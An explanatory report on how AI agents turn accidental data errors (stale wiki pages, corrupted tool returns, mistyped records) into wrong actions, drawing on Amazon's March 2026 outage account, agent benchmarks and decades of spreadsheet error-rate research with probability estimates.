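# How AI agents turn mistakes in their data into wrong actions

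## What it means for an agent to act on wrong data

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools and using what they return. The tools may search documents, query a database, run code, send a payment or change a system setting. Much of this work relies on records that people typed, copied or forgot to update. When a record is wrong, an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still pay the wrong amount or change the wrong account. This report covers wrong actions caused by accidental data errors, with no attacker involved.

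### The Amazon wiki incident

Amazon's retail website had several outages within about a week in March 2026. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Staff write and edit the pages of an internal wiki for one another, and a page goes out of date when the system it describes changes and nobody revises the text.

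Amazon published this account to rebut press coverage that had started with the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper quoted a briefing note for a March 10 meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (how much else a failure takes down) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the Financial Times, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement. It attributed the wiki incident to a user error, "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. The two sides still disagree about how much AI contributed to the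 outages overall. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) repeats the newspaper's report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting.

The link that some headlines draw between the old wiki and the largest outage is doubtful. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon attributed that outage, which lasted nearly six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, to "a software code deployment". NDTV, restating Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a separate disruption on March 2, when customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Those documents name Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the triggers. The March 2 disruption seems to match the wiki incident better, though Amazon's statement doesn't date that incident.

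Whichever outage it was, a person made the change. The AI tool gave advice based on an old page, and the engineer had a chance to question that advice before acting. An agent with permission to make the change itself would have removed that chance, unless someone had added another check.

### Reading and writing

In retrieval, an agent sends a query to a document store, a database or the web and gets back the matching passages or records. A tool return is whatever comes back from a tool call, such as a passage, a database row, the output of a calculation or an error message. The software around the model adds each return to the history of the task, and the model chooses its next step from that history. A wrong value that enters the history therefore stays available to every later step.

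A write is an action that changes something outside the model, such as a database record, a payment, a sent message or a system setting. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark tools that make no such changes as read-only, and mark the others as destructive or merely additive. Another label shows whether a call is safe to repeat, which is true of looking up an invoice but not of paying one. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as one that can make destructive changes. Software that runs an agent can use the labels to allow searches and ask a person to confirm a deletion. The labels are hints, which a developer can get wrong, and they describe only what the tool does, not whether the data it receives is correct. If a company owes $1,480 but an accurately labeled payment tool receives the figure $14,800, the tool will send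 $14,800.

DAPLab, Columbia University's Data, Agents, and Processes Lab, uses taxes to illustrate the difference between a wrong answer and a wrong action. An agent that misreads financial records while estimating revenue gives a wrong answer. If the same agent files the taxes, it overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents, so the same misreading can lead to a penalty. DAPLab also argues that the usual database protections don't govern what an agent does with a value after reading it. Access control determines who may read or change the data, and integrity constraints determine what the database will store.

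The distinction between read-only agents and agents with write access is less firm in practice than in the definitions. If users do whatever a read-only agent recommends, it works almost like one with write access. Amazon's AI tool, for example, only gave advice, but a person followed it and made a wrong change.

### Source errors, corrupted returns and stale data

A source error is a mistake in the stored data itself. If a clerk enters an invoice for $1,480 as $14,800, every agent that reads that cell correctly will still get the wrong amount.

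In a corrupted return, the stored data is right but the tool returns something else. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the store with the highest revenue. The table lists Store B with $450,000, but the tool returns Store A with $450,000. The amount passes a check that it is positive and within the normal range. Only a check of which store the amount belongs to would catch the error.

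Ordinary software maintenance can cause a tool to return wrong data without an error message. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that summarizes a user's interests. The user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the tool returns "local sports". After an update that gives too much weight to the word "blockchain", it returns "blockchain" for the same user. Zhang and colleagues call this a silent error, because the call completes in the correct format and no error message appears. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures that show the agent an error message from failures that return a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. Most errors in source data are also quiet, since a mistyped amount usually still has the right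 type and shape.

Stale data was right when someone recorded it but no longer is. Amazon's wiki page is one example. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) created another in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by rewriting search results to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current chancellor.

These should be kept apart because they need different corrections. Rereading the source can fix a corrupted return. Tao and Yin left their tables intact so that agents could go back to them, and used scripts to confirm that reading the raw data recovered the right answer in all 119 tasks where the altered return clearly changed it. That result assumes the tool returns a wrong value only once. If the fault persists, a second call may return the same wrong value, and the agent needs a way to read the data without that tool.

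An agent can't correct an error in the source data by rereading it. It opens the cell again and finds $14,800 again, and the agreement between the two readings may make the figure look confirmed. The correction has to come from another source, such as the original invoice, the purchase order or the supplier. Rereading doesn't expose stale data either, since the value itself may not show its age. Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of their benchmark because recognizing one "requires prior or time-indexed evidence that the agent does not observe". A date on the record would help, as would a newer record that contradicts it.

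Researchers often corrupt the data returned to an agent but leave the source intact, so that they know the right answer and can check whether the agent finds it. An agent in such a test can still get the correct value from the source, which isn't possible when the source itself is wrong. Recovery rates from these tests therefore probably overstate how often agents would recover from an error in the source, such as a mistyped spreadsheet entry.

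Some cases fit the scheme only loosely. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified a standard test of retail agents by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Every stored record was accurate, but the agent had the wrong one. This is closest to a corrupted return because a better lookup corrects it. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, agents completed tasks about as often as they did without the second customer, provided the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

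### Accidents and attacks

People can also put wrong data where an agent will read it on purpose. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar event, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false material in the documents an agent consults or in the data that developers use to train a model. This report does not cover these attacks, and catalogs of agent failures commonly separate them from other data errors. *AgentCheck* (2026), a system for testing agents, lists outdated values, conflicting values and empty results under data quality, and hidden instructions under security. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists unit errors, stale references and mix-ups between versions of an object as nonmalicious faults, separate from adversarial behavior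 such as faking a tool's success.

An agent may be unable to tell a planted false price from a mistyped one, because both can be the same number in the same cell. *AgentCheck* counts a fabricated fact among its security faults. Attacks and mistakes still differ in how often they occur and in what stops them. An attacker chooses the value that does the most damage and can try again after a failure. Typing mistakes are not deliberate and do not adapt to checks, so past counts are a reasonable guide to future ones. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch a misplaced decimal point.

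Terms in this field can be misleading. Tao and Yin use "poisoning" for altered tool returns that simulate tool errors and contain no malicious instructions.

### From a wrong cell to a wrong payment

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example to convert error rates into numbers of payments. A company keeps 10,000 supplier invoices in a spreadsheet, one per row, with the supplier's name, the invoice number, a bank account and the amount due. Staff typed some of the amounts, and formulas calculate the others from quantities and prices. An agent goes down the rows and calls a payment tool once for each. Its instructions are sound, it has permission to pay, and nobody is attacking it.

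A wrong payment requires a chain of five links, and a break in any of them prevents it.

1. An error exists. The clerk has typed $14,800 for $1,480, or a supplier has changed banks and nobody has updated the account number.
2. The agent reads it. A wrong phone number in a column the agent never opens costs nothing. Even in experiments that set out to deliver errors, some miss: in Tao and Yin's main tests, an altered return reached the agent in 74 to 86 percent of runs, depending on the software framework that ran it.
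3. The agent accepts it. It uses the value without resolving whether the value is right, as models often do: Yang and colleagues measured an average adoption rate of 68 percent for plausible false search results.
4. Nothing catches it. The company may have a rule that rejects payments above a limit or a person who approves each batch, and the bank may compare the account number with the holder's name. Each of these stops only the errors that show up in what it compares.
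5. The write takes effect. The money leaves the account. Staff can restore an overwritten database record from a backup, but they may struggle to recover a payment from a stranger.

The Amazon incident follows the same order, with a person at the end. The AI tool based its advice on a stale wiki page, the engineer did not catch the problem, and the change took effect. Amazon's remark about an error with too broad an impact concerns the last step. Much of the argument in the press was about the AI tool's role.

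An agent can reason well and still accept a wrong value. Zhao and colleagues tested models on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of a customer called Sophia Silva when two reservations matched the name. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never acted on the first match when the search result showed one reservation but gave a count of two. When the search returned the first match alone, with no sign of another, they acted on it in 93 to 100 percent of runs. A wrong amount in an invoice row often carries no sign that it is wrong, so a more capable model may improve the third link less than its general ability would suggest.

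### Why spreadsheets are the comparison

The first link, how often the data is wrong, is the hardest to measure. Companies tend to discover wrong records one at a time, after something has gone wrong, and have little reason to publish a count. Spreadsheets, which organizations of every kind use for budgets, price lists, payroll and invoices, are an exception. Researchers have spent decades measuring their error rates by auditing working spreadsheets and watching people build new ones.

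Spreadsheet errors are also hard to notice, like errors in the data an agent receives. A wrong cell usually looks like the cells around it. Formulas pass its value on without warning, and the total looks normal to whoever reads it, just as a wrong tool result looks normal to an agent when its format is correct. Agents also read spreadsheets directly, as in the invoice example, where the spreadsheet error is also the error in the agent's data.

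Error rates measured in spreadsheets may not hold for wiki pages or customer records. The comparison is weakest for stale data, because an auditor who checks formulas and typed entries against the original paperwork will accept a bank account number that was correct last year but has since changed. The agent will then pay into the old account.

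## How often spreadsheets contain errors

In field audits, inspectors look for errors in spreadsheets that organizations already use. These are like the files an agent would read, but the inspectors miss some errors. In development experiments, people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known solution. Researchers can then count every error, but the spreadsheets are small and nobody relies on them.

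Studies of both kinds report the share of spreadsheets with errors, the share of cells with errors (the cell error rate), or both. The two figures can differ enormously. A file with one wrong cell among 5,000 counts as a spreadsheet with errors, but its cell error rate is only 0.02%.

### Field audits

Many of the figures cited on spreadsheet errors go back to Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) compiled seven audits. Two came from the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, and two from Butler, who reported on spreadsheets that British businesses had submitted with their taxes. Davies and Ikin examined 19 spreadsheets from ten organizations. Hicks and Lukasik, in separate audits, inspected a total of three large spreadsheets.

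| Auditor | Year | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin | 1987 | 19 | 21% | Serious errors |
| Butler | 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Hicks | 1995 | 1 | 100% | Not stated |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 1997 | 23 | 91% | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 1997 | 22 | 91% | Major errors |
| Lukasik | 1998 | 2 | 100% | Not stated |
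| Butler | 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to require more tax |

Across all seven audits, about 24% of the spreadsheets had errors. Panko gave more weight to the four audits from 1997 onward because most of the older ones used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors. The four later audits found errors in 49 of 54 spreadsheets, or 91%.

Better methods may not explain the whole jump. The share of spreadsheets in which Butler found errors rose from 11% in 1992 to 86% in 2000, even though Butler used the same procedure both times, according to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), by the same three researchers, describes that procedure. Tax auditors had thousands of spreadsheets to check, so they picked out the high-risk ones for detailed inspection. The seven spreadsheets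 from 2000 may therefore have been chosen because they already looked suspicious.

Three of the four audits behind the 91% figure counted only substantial errors, so trivial slips don't explain it. The bigger doubt is whether the 45 spreadsheets the accounting firms audited were typical. Clients probably pay for an audit when a spreadsheet is large, important or suspect. Such spreadsheets may have more errors than average, or fewer if they were prepared more carefully.

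Three of the auditors also reported cell error rates. Hicks found errors in 1.2% of cells, and Lukasik found them in 2.2% and 2.5% of the cells in two spreadsheets. In 2000, Butler reported a rate of 0.4%, counting only formula cells. Panko's definition of the cell error rate includes only original errors, so it excludes cells that are wrong only because they draw on another wrong cell.

### The origin of the 94% figure

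Panko's 2005 update kept the audits from 1995 onward and added two more. Clermont and colleagues audited three workbooks at an industrial firm, and Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 financial models for large projects. Panko counted all 33 as having errors, which brought the total to 83 of 88 spreadsheets, or 94%. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, leaves out Clermont's three workbooks and also gives 94%, out of 85 spreadsheets.

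Powell and colleagues point out that Lawrence and Lee's models don't belong in a count of errors in finished spreadsheets. The auditors reviewed initial versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. They recorded "issues" to discuss with the developers, and Lawrence and Lee didn't explain how an issue related to a confirmed error.

Excluding Lawrence and Lee's 30 models barely changes the share of spreadsheets with errors, which falls to 53 of 58, or 91%, but it greatly lowers the cell error rate. In Panko's update, that rate averaged 5.2% across the 43 spreadsheets for which it was known. Lawrence and Lee's 30 models had issues in 6.9% of their unique formulas (formulas that aren't copies of another), while the other 13 spreadsheets averaged about 1.3%.

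The 94% figure has since lost most of its context. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (2008) still correctly described it as the share of reviewed spreadsheets that had errors. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, wrote that about 94% of spreadsheets "in use" contained faults, citing papers from 2007 and 2009. They reviewed publications up to June 2022 and audited no spreadsheets themselves. A press release about the review was then headlined *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The headline's figure therefore rests on audits from about 1995 to 2004, which give no basis for the word "critical".

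Inspectors who spend days on a large business spreadsheet seem to nearly always find something wrong. The figure doesn't apply to small lists, and it doesn't measure how many cells are wrong or how much the errors matter. Panko's sources disagree about how serious the errors are. Coopers & Lybrand found that 91% of the spreadsheets it checked were off by at least 5%, while consultants who audit spreadsheets professionally told Panko in 2003 that about 5% had serious errors.

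The recent publications repeat old counts, so they can't show whether error rates have changed. Many people now share spreadsheets online or have AI models write their formulas, and either habit could have raised or lowered the rates.

### Development experiments

In 2000, Panko compiled experiments in which 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets. At least one error appeared in 51% of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

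In one of these experiments, *Hitting the Wall*, Panko asked 72 business students to work out a bid for building a wall, a task chosen to be easy that required no knowledge of accounting or any other specialty. The students made only 0.4 errors per spreadsheet on average, and 1.7% of cells were wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error. A low cell error rate can lead to wrong results in many spreadsheets because a result is usually wrong if any cell it depends on is wrong.

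The experiments don't all count the same cells:

- The highest rate, 21%, covers formula cells only and includes errors that participants hadn't yet had a chance to correct. A similar study found 9.3%.
- Janvrin and Morrison's rates of 7% to 17% cover only the cells that link one spreadsheet to another.
- Rates over whole spreadsheets ran from 1.0% to 5.6%.

Panko later calculated an average error rate of 3.9% per spreadsheet cell across 14 experiments, in which 967 participants worked alone. The average has no common rule for which cells count and probably mixes rates for formula cells with rates for whole spreadsheets, so "a few percent" is a safer reading than a precise value.

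People made fewer spreadsheet errors in groups than alone in some experiments. In one, 86% of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three, and the cell error rate fell from 4.6% to 1.0%. In an earlier experiment, pairs produced spreadsheets with errors about as often as individuals (78% compared with 79%), and groups of four did so only somewhat less often (64%).

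Panko and Sprague found no statistically significant difference in error rates between experienced and inexperienced spreadsheet builders on the wall task. They gave it to undergraduates, MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets at work, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. The experienced group had the lowest cell error rate, 1.1% against 2.1% and 2.2%, but it had only 17 members, about four of whom made an error. That sample is too small to rule out a real benefit from experience. Panko also cites studies of other kinds of work, which commonly find that inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and the wall results fit that ratio. Even if experience halved a 2% error rate, a large spreadsheet would still contain many wrong cells.

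Spreadsheet builders are also poor judges of their own accuracy. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, participants estimated the chance that they had made an error while building their spreadsheet. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. This is a reason to discount the one study in Powell and colleagues' review that found errors to be no great problem, because that study relied on users' reports about themselves.

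### Error rates in other kinds of work

Panko argues that spreadsheet builders make errors about as often as people do in other mental work. Researchers who study human error call the long-run average number of errors per 100 actions the base error rate. Panko puts this rate at about 0.5% for simple physical actions such as flipping a switch. It is usually between 1% and 5% for writing, calculating and programming.

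Software provides the largest body of evidence, because companies have programmers read code line by line in search of errors and keep records of what they find. Panko lists four collections of such records:

- More than 6,000 inspections in industry found errors in 1.9% of lines.
- The National Software Quality Experiment found them in 2.0%.
- Cisco's 2,500 inspections found them in 3.2%.
- AT&T's records, which cover 2.5 million lines of code, put the rate at 3.7%.

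The 3.9% average from spreadsheet experiments is close to the top of the 1% to 5% range for professional programmers. The comparison is imperfect, because a line of code isn't the same unit as a cell and the range is wide enough that many error rates would fall within it. It is still good evidence against the objection that the students in the experiments were unusually careless because their tasks were artificial.

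Programmers remove most of their errors through testing. Formal testing takes up about a third of the effort in software development, and after several rounds, about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contain errors. People rarely test spreadsheets formally, so a working spreadsheet may keep more of its original errors than a finished program does.

Working conditions also affect error rates. By one set of estimates that Panko reproduces, moderately high stress doubles a skilled worker's error rate on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. Powell, Baker and Lawson asked spreadsheet developers what kept them from building better spreadsheets, and the most common answer was time pressure.

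### Types of error

Panko and Halverson divided errors that produce a wrong number into three groups. Mechanical errors are slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. In a logic error, the builder chooses the wrong calculation or expresses it wrongly, such as by subtracting a discount from an invoice total twice. An omission leaves out something the calculation needs, such as a delivery charge.

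In one experiment, 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. These proportions depend heavily on the task. In a version of the wall experiment, 53% of errors were omissions and 3% were mechanical. The instructions mentioned crews of two working three eight-hour days, and many participants forgot to multiply by one of those numbers.

Other practices, which Panko and Halverson call qualitative errors, are risky but not yet wrong. A builder might hard-code a tax rate by typing it directly into a formula, which works until the rate changes. Someone might enter the same price in two places and later update only one. In the invoice example, a clerk might type an amount over the formula that calculates it. The amount is right that day, but it stays the same when the quantity changes. A survey of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets found numbers typed over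 formulas in about 30% of them.

Spreadsheet software can also introduce errors when nobody has mistyped anything. Excel's default settings turn some gene names into dates or decimal numbers. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta scanned leading genomics journals in 2016 and found such conversions in about a fifth of the papers that came with Excel gene lists, a result quoted in Language Log's *New frontiers in dataset corruption*.

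### The critique by Powell, Baker and Lawson

Powell and colleagues accept that errors are common in working spreadsheets, but they argue that the published studies can't support a reliable error rate, largely because of problems with definitions. Many studies never defined an error, and those that did used different definitions. The line between a wrong number and a risky practice is vague, so careful researchers can disagree about whether a particular cell contains an error. Causes are even harder to classify, because an auditor who finds a wrong formula in a finished file usually can't tell whether its builder mistyped it or misunderstood the problem.

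The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Clermont audited 60,446 cells and counted 1,832 of them (3.0%) as errors. Only 241 (0.4% of all cells) were quantitative errors, the kind that produces a wrong number.

The samples and methods raise further doubts. Three of the seven sources behind the 94% were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about how the auditors looked for errors. Few studies described their spreadsheets' size, purpose or stage of completion. The spreadsheets with a known purpose were often specialized, such as small-business tax returns and project finance models, so it is unclear whether the results apply to a price list or a payroll file.

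Powell and colleagues are most skeptical about applying laboratory error rates to the workplace. In an experiment, one person typically builds a small spreadsheet quickly and rarely uses it again. Workplace spreadsheets are typically large, a team develops them over a long period, and repeated use gives people chances to notice mistakes. Experiments that recorded errors as people entered formulas found them in 11% to 21% of cells, but that count included errors the participants later fixed. Powell and colleagues compare this to typing, where a writer may get 5% to 10% of keystrokes wrong and still produce a document with well under 1% of its characters wrong.

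This objection is weaker against development experiments such as the wall task, which checked completed spreadsheets. The difference in size and use remains, and it could raise or lower the error rate, since people can make more errors in a large file but have more chances to correct them if they use it for a long time.

### The Dartmouth audits

For *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson then audited 50 working spreadsheets from companies, public bodies and the web. Trained students and recent graduates ran two programs that flag suspicious cells, then examined the remaining formulas. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas.

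The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, or 94%. Of the 270,722 formula cells, 4,855 (1.8%) contained an error. That count includes 2,111 cells with hard-coded numbers, which often give the right result. Without them, the rate is about 1.0%. One spreadsheet contained 1,711 of the error cells, more than a third of the total, so a typical spreadsheet would have a lower error rate than the pooled figure suggests.

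The 4,855 cells with errors came from 483 separate mistakes. Each mistake affected about ten cells on average, because people copy formulas down columns and across rows. If the formula for the amount due in the invoice file is wrong, the agent may find the same error in many rows.

The true rate may be higher than these audits found. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that their method missed errors, especially ones that software can't flag. The inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and couldn't question the people who built them. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

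In a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets, five from each of five organizations. Two researchers inspected each file independently, then reviewed every suspicious item with the file's developer. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 were errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. If Lawrence and Lee's issues had turned out to be errors at the same rate, their 6.9% figure would fall to about 2%, though the two teams may have defined an issue differently.

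The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected result changed. For 47 of the 117 errors, the result did not change, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. Such an error does no harm until one of the two values changes.

The other 70 errors changed a result and were spread over 11 of the 25 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for 66 of them, and 47 of those changes were under 10%. Four errors changed a result by more than 100%. In dollars, 24 errors came to less than $10,000 each, while the largest exceeded $110 million. Few of the spreadsheets had errors that their developers thought would make them useless. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and considered the answer close enough. An agent that pays the exact amount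 in such a cell has no way to detect that the developer accepted it as an approximation.

People did not seem to take more care with riskier spreadsheets. One for scheduling nurses and doctors was nearly perfect, even though a mistake in it would have been easy to spot and fix. Others that a financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were complex and prone to error.

All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) calculates that this was very unlikely to be luck and suggests that the firm had a rigorous testing process. But Croll singled out the firm after seeing the results, which weakens the calculation, and nobody documented such a process. Still, 16 of the other 20 spreadsheets had errors, so the difference between organizations was large. The volunteers chose which files to submit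 and had to understand them well, which may have kept the worst ones out.

### Errors in typed data

These rates mostly cover errors in formulas, but an agent that pays invoices often reads values that someone typed. Only 6 of the 483 mistakes in the audit of 50 spreadsheets were wrong input data. Panko also reports that mistyped numbers were quite rare in experiments.

Neither result shows that typed data is reliable. Participants in the experiments only had to copy a few numbers from a short text. The auditors could see when a formula was illogical, but they had nothing to check typed amounts against. Powell and colleagues found that most spreadsheets don't document where their data comes from, and that even the original developer would have trouble checking it. Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers whose organizations rely on spreadsheets, and the managers mentioned inaccurate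 data more often than any other problem.

The audits give no direct estimate of the error rate for the typed amounts in the invoice file. The base rate of one error in 200 simple actions is a possible starting point, but it comes from tasks like flipping switches and doesn't account for errors that the clerk notices and corrects.

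## How a wrong cell reaches results and decisions

A wrong cell does harm only when a person or a program uses a number that depends on it, and that number may be several formulas away. In the invoice file, the amount due is calculated from a quantity, a price and perhaps a discount, and a summary sheet may add up each supplier's amounts. A mistake in any of those cells usually makes the supplier's total wrong. Researchers call a wrong final result a bottom-line error.

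### The chance of a bottom-line error

Suppose that n cells feed a result and each has the same chance, e, of containing a mistake. A single cell is right with probability 1 − e. If mistakes occur independently, all n cells are right with probability (1 − e)^n. The result is wrong when at least one cell is wrong, so

E = 1 − (1 − e)^n

Here E is the chance of a bottom-line error and e is the cell error rate. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) credits the formula to a 1955 work by Lorge and Solomon.

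If a result depends on 25 cells and the error rate is 1%, the chance that the result is wrong is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. At 3.9%, the average error rate from development experiments, the chance rises to about 63%. A result that depends on 100 cells has the same 63% chance of being wrong at an error rate of 1%.

| Cells feeding the result | e = 0.4% | e = 1% | e = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 15% |
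| 25 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 33% | 63% | 98% |

Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that many people underestimate the chance that a spreadsheet contains an error. Given an error rate of 5% per formula, they put the chance at only 15% or 20%. With ten formulas, it is about 40%.

The value of n depends on whether the question is about one result or all of them. Panko applies the formula to spreadsheets with 100 cells in chains of calculation, which could mean one chain of 100 cells or 25 separate chains of four. With 25 short chains and an error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 25 results is wrong, but only a 4% chance that any particular result is. An agent that reads one result from such a file is therefore much less likely to use a wrong number than an agent that acts on all 25.

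The formula's prediction is close for the small spreadsheets from the wall experiment. Students made an average of 0.4 errors each and got 1.7% of cells wrong, which implies about 24 cells per spreadsheet. The formula predicts that 34% of spreadsheets that size would contain an error, and 38% did.

### Errors that occur together

The formula fits working spreadsheets less well, because their errors cluster. Powell and colleagues confirmed 117 errors in 25 files, an average of 4.7 per file. If the errors had fallen at random across files of equal size, fewer than one file in 100 would have had none. Nine of the 25 had none, while two files from one organization had 22 and 44. Differences in file size explain some of the spread, but the people who built the files probably differed in skill and care too.

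For the same average error rate, fewer results are wrong when errors are clustered in some spreadsheets than when they are spread evenly. Suppose half of a company's spreadsheets have a cell error rate of 2% and the other half have no errors. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a 100-cell result is wrong is 43%, compared with 63% if every spreadsheet had a 1% error rate. In the spreadsheets with errors, the chance is 87%.

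Errors in the same file can also be related. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) assumes that errors in different cells are independent, but warns that this may not hold for cells that are close together or use similar functions. For example, a clerk who misunderstands a discount rule will probably get it wrong in every cell that uses it.

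Using a single value of e also ignores differences between simple and complicated cells. Bregar (2008), in *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models*, gives two versions of the same calculation, one in five cells and the other in nine. At an error rate of 1% per cell, the calculated chance of error is 5% for the shorter version and 9% for the longer one. But the shorter version does most of the calculation in one formula with six cell references and three levels of nesting, and Bregar argues that such a formula is considerably more likely to be wrong. Bregar proposes adjusting e for each cell's complexity but had not tested the proposed measures.

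Copied formulas are the clearest case of errors that aren't independent. If the original is wrong, every copy usually is too, so 100 copies aren't 100 separate chances of a mistake. Suppose a total depends on 100 cells, which contain ten formulas copied into ten cells each. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of error is 63% if all 100 cells are treated as independent, but 10% if each formula is counted once.

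Even a low error rate per formula makes at least one error likely in a large spreadsheet. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) describes a spreadsheet with 67,013 formula cells but only 351 unique formulas. At an error rate of 1% per unique formula, the chance of at least one error is 97%. The same calculation gives between 81% and 94% for four other spreadsheets Pryor had reviewed. Pryor found these predictions hard to check because almost nobody had written down what the spreadsheets were supposed to calculate.

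The formula works properly only if e and n are based on the same unit. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) recommends counting an error once, however many copies or dependent cells it spoils. Researchers then need the number of original formulas, which they count in different ways. Bradley and McDaid count a block of adjacent copies as one unique formula, but count it again if the same formula reappears after a blank column. Panko counts it as one root formula for the whole file. Neither count is quite right, because copying can introduce errors, such as a reference that should have stayed on one cell but moved down with each row.

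In the invoice file, copying a formula changes how the wrong payments are distributed. If clerks typed all 10,000 amounts separately and got 1% wrong, the file would contain about 100 wrong amounts. If one copied formula calculated every amount and had a 1% chance of being wrong, then among 100 companies with such a file, on average 99 would have no wrong amounts from this cause and one would have 10,000. The average is about 100 wrong amounts per file in both cases, but the copied formula can produce a much larger loss before anyone reacts.

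### Errors that change nothing or cancel out

In the audit by Powell and colleagues, 40% of the confirmed errors changed no result, which contradicts Panko's earlier claim, made in 2000, that "an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet will produce an incorrect bottom-line value". If 40% of errors elsewhere also changed no result, an error rate of 1% per cell would act like a rate of 0.6%, and the chance of getting a wrong result from 100 cells would fall from 63% to 45%.

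That adjustment is rough. Powell and colleagues had expected most spreadsheets to calculate a few key results, but many calculated hundreds or thousands that no other cell used. They therefore had to judge which affected cell mattered most, and they often chose the cell that contained the error. They also suggest that developers watch the important results and correct errors there, so the errors that survive are disproportionately harmless. A newly built spreadsheet hasn't yet been through that correction.

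Two errors can also cancel. If one invoice is $500 too high and another is $500 too low, the total is right, although the formula counts it as wrong. Canceling protects a manager who looks only at the total, but an agent that pays each invoice still makes two wrong payments.

These exceptions mostly make the formula's answer too high. Omissions tend to make it too low. For example, a delivery charge that nobody entered has no cell, so neither e nor n includes it. For a particular spreadsheet, E is best read as a rough estimate of how quickly small error rates add up.

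### How errors leave the workbook

Many results go into another file, a report or a payment system. Pryor calls spreadsheets "linked" whenever one uses another's results, whether through an automatic link, by copying and pasting, or by typing numbers in from a printed page. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) treats faults in these links as a separate category, which includes incomplete references to external sources and summary tables that nobody has refreshed.

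Errors from linking, copying and reusing spreadsheets are fairly common. Of the 45 managers and analysts whom Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, 22% had come across links that broke or failed to update, and the same share mentioned copy-and-paste errors. Nearly half had met errors that came from reusing an old spreadsheet. One person had inherited a model whose assumptions page was no longer connected to the calculations, so changing an assumption there had no effect on the results.

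An automatic link at least records where a number came from, and a correction in the source can reach the other file. But it may not get there if Excel is set to recalculate only when the user asks. A user can then change an input and still see the old result. Pryor warns that this setting affects every open workbook.

Pasting a value copies the number without its source or the assumptions behind it. Pryor reviewed a spreadsheet that used rates from a second workbook. Staff would open the second workbook, change its settings to suit the job, copy the resulting rates across, and often close it without saving. This left no record of the assumptions behind the rates, so Pryor could not tell whether those assumptions matched the rest of the model. Someone who later corrects an error in the source also has to find every place where people pasted the old value.

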